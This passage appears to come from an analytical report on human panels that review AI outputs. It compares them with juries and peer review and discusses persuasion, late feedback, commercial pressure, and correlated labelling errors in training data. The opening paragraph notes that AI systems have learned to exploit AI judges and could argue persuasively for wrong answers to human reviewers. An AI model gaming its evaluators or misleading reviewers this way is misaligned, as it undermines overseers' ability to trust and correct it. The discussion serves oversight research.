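In the laboratory, arguments for wrong answers to logic puzzles persuaded no student who already had the right one. That finding is less reassuring for panels reviewing AI outputs, because other students wrote those arguments and nobody selected them for their power to mislead. An AI's best argument for a wrong dose might be much more persuasive. Researchers have measured how an AI learns to exploit AI judges, but such exploitation of human panels remains a prediction. It is reasonable for reviewers to rely less on how convincing an argument sounds and more on evidence they can check elsewhere.

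### Late answers and unequal costs

AISI assumes that an output has a true quality, even if reviewers can't see it immediately. A programmer may discover a fault only when the code fails months later, and a company may never hear about a patient who followed bad advice. Because reviewers may find out late or never whether they were right, review panels are more like mock juries and grant panels than groups solving puzzles, and it is harder to learn which reviewers deserve more weight.

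Studies of scientific peer review support the comparison. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In Kim and colleagues' own study, pairs of experts agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. Some of that gap is expected by chance, because most criticisms were correct and significance had three grades instead of two. These results are for paper reviewers, so it is an inference that panels reviewing AI will vary as much.

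Criminal juries treat convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one, and Article 14(5) similarly makes it harder to act against someone based on a match. Evidence about criminal juries therefore applies better to that rule than to a panel deciding whether to release medical advice, where missing a danger may be much worse than blocking a good answer. Experiments have measured how the standard of proof affects mock juries, but they haven't tested whether a standard that favours blocking would reverse the effect.

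### Pressure to release, and decisions that become training data

Courts try to exclude jurors who would gain from a verdict, but a reviewer at an AI company may own shares in it, report to the person responsible for the launch, or know that a delay will inconvenience everyone in the room. Gaube and colleagues include economic requirements in their definition of human oversight, which often has to operate within them. Commercial pressure weakens comparisons with juries and with laboratory groups of strangers. Findings on rank and conformity probably apply more strongly, since a junior reviewer has more to lose than Asch's participants did. This is an inference from how companies work. Measuring the effect of commercial pressure would require access that companies have little reason to grant, although a study could compare the verdicts of employees and outsiders on the same outputs.

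A jury's verdict normally settles one case, whereas a review panel's decision may also change the system it is reviewing. Gaube and colleagues describe retraining as one way for overseers to intervene, and AISI treats human judgments as training signals. Appeal court rulings are partly similar because they guide later cases, but other judges can read and question the reasons for a ruling, while a training label usually comes without reasons.

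When an AI is trained on a panel's decisions, shared mistakes are more serious than they look in most group experiments. Suppose two panels each wrongly approve 50 of 1,000 medical answers. If the first panel's errors are scattered across unrelated subjects, training may dilute many of them. If the second panel's 50 answers all contain the same mistake, such as an instruction to take a weekly medicine every day, the AI may learn it and repeat it in answers that no panel reviews. This argument depends on how the developer uses the labels, and nobody appears to have tested it by training one model on the decisions of a panel that discusses its cases and another on separate votes. Until then, developers should check a panel's errors for common patterns before training on its decisions.
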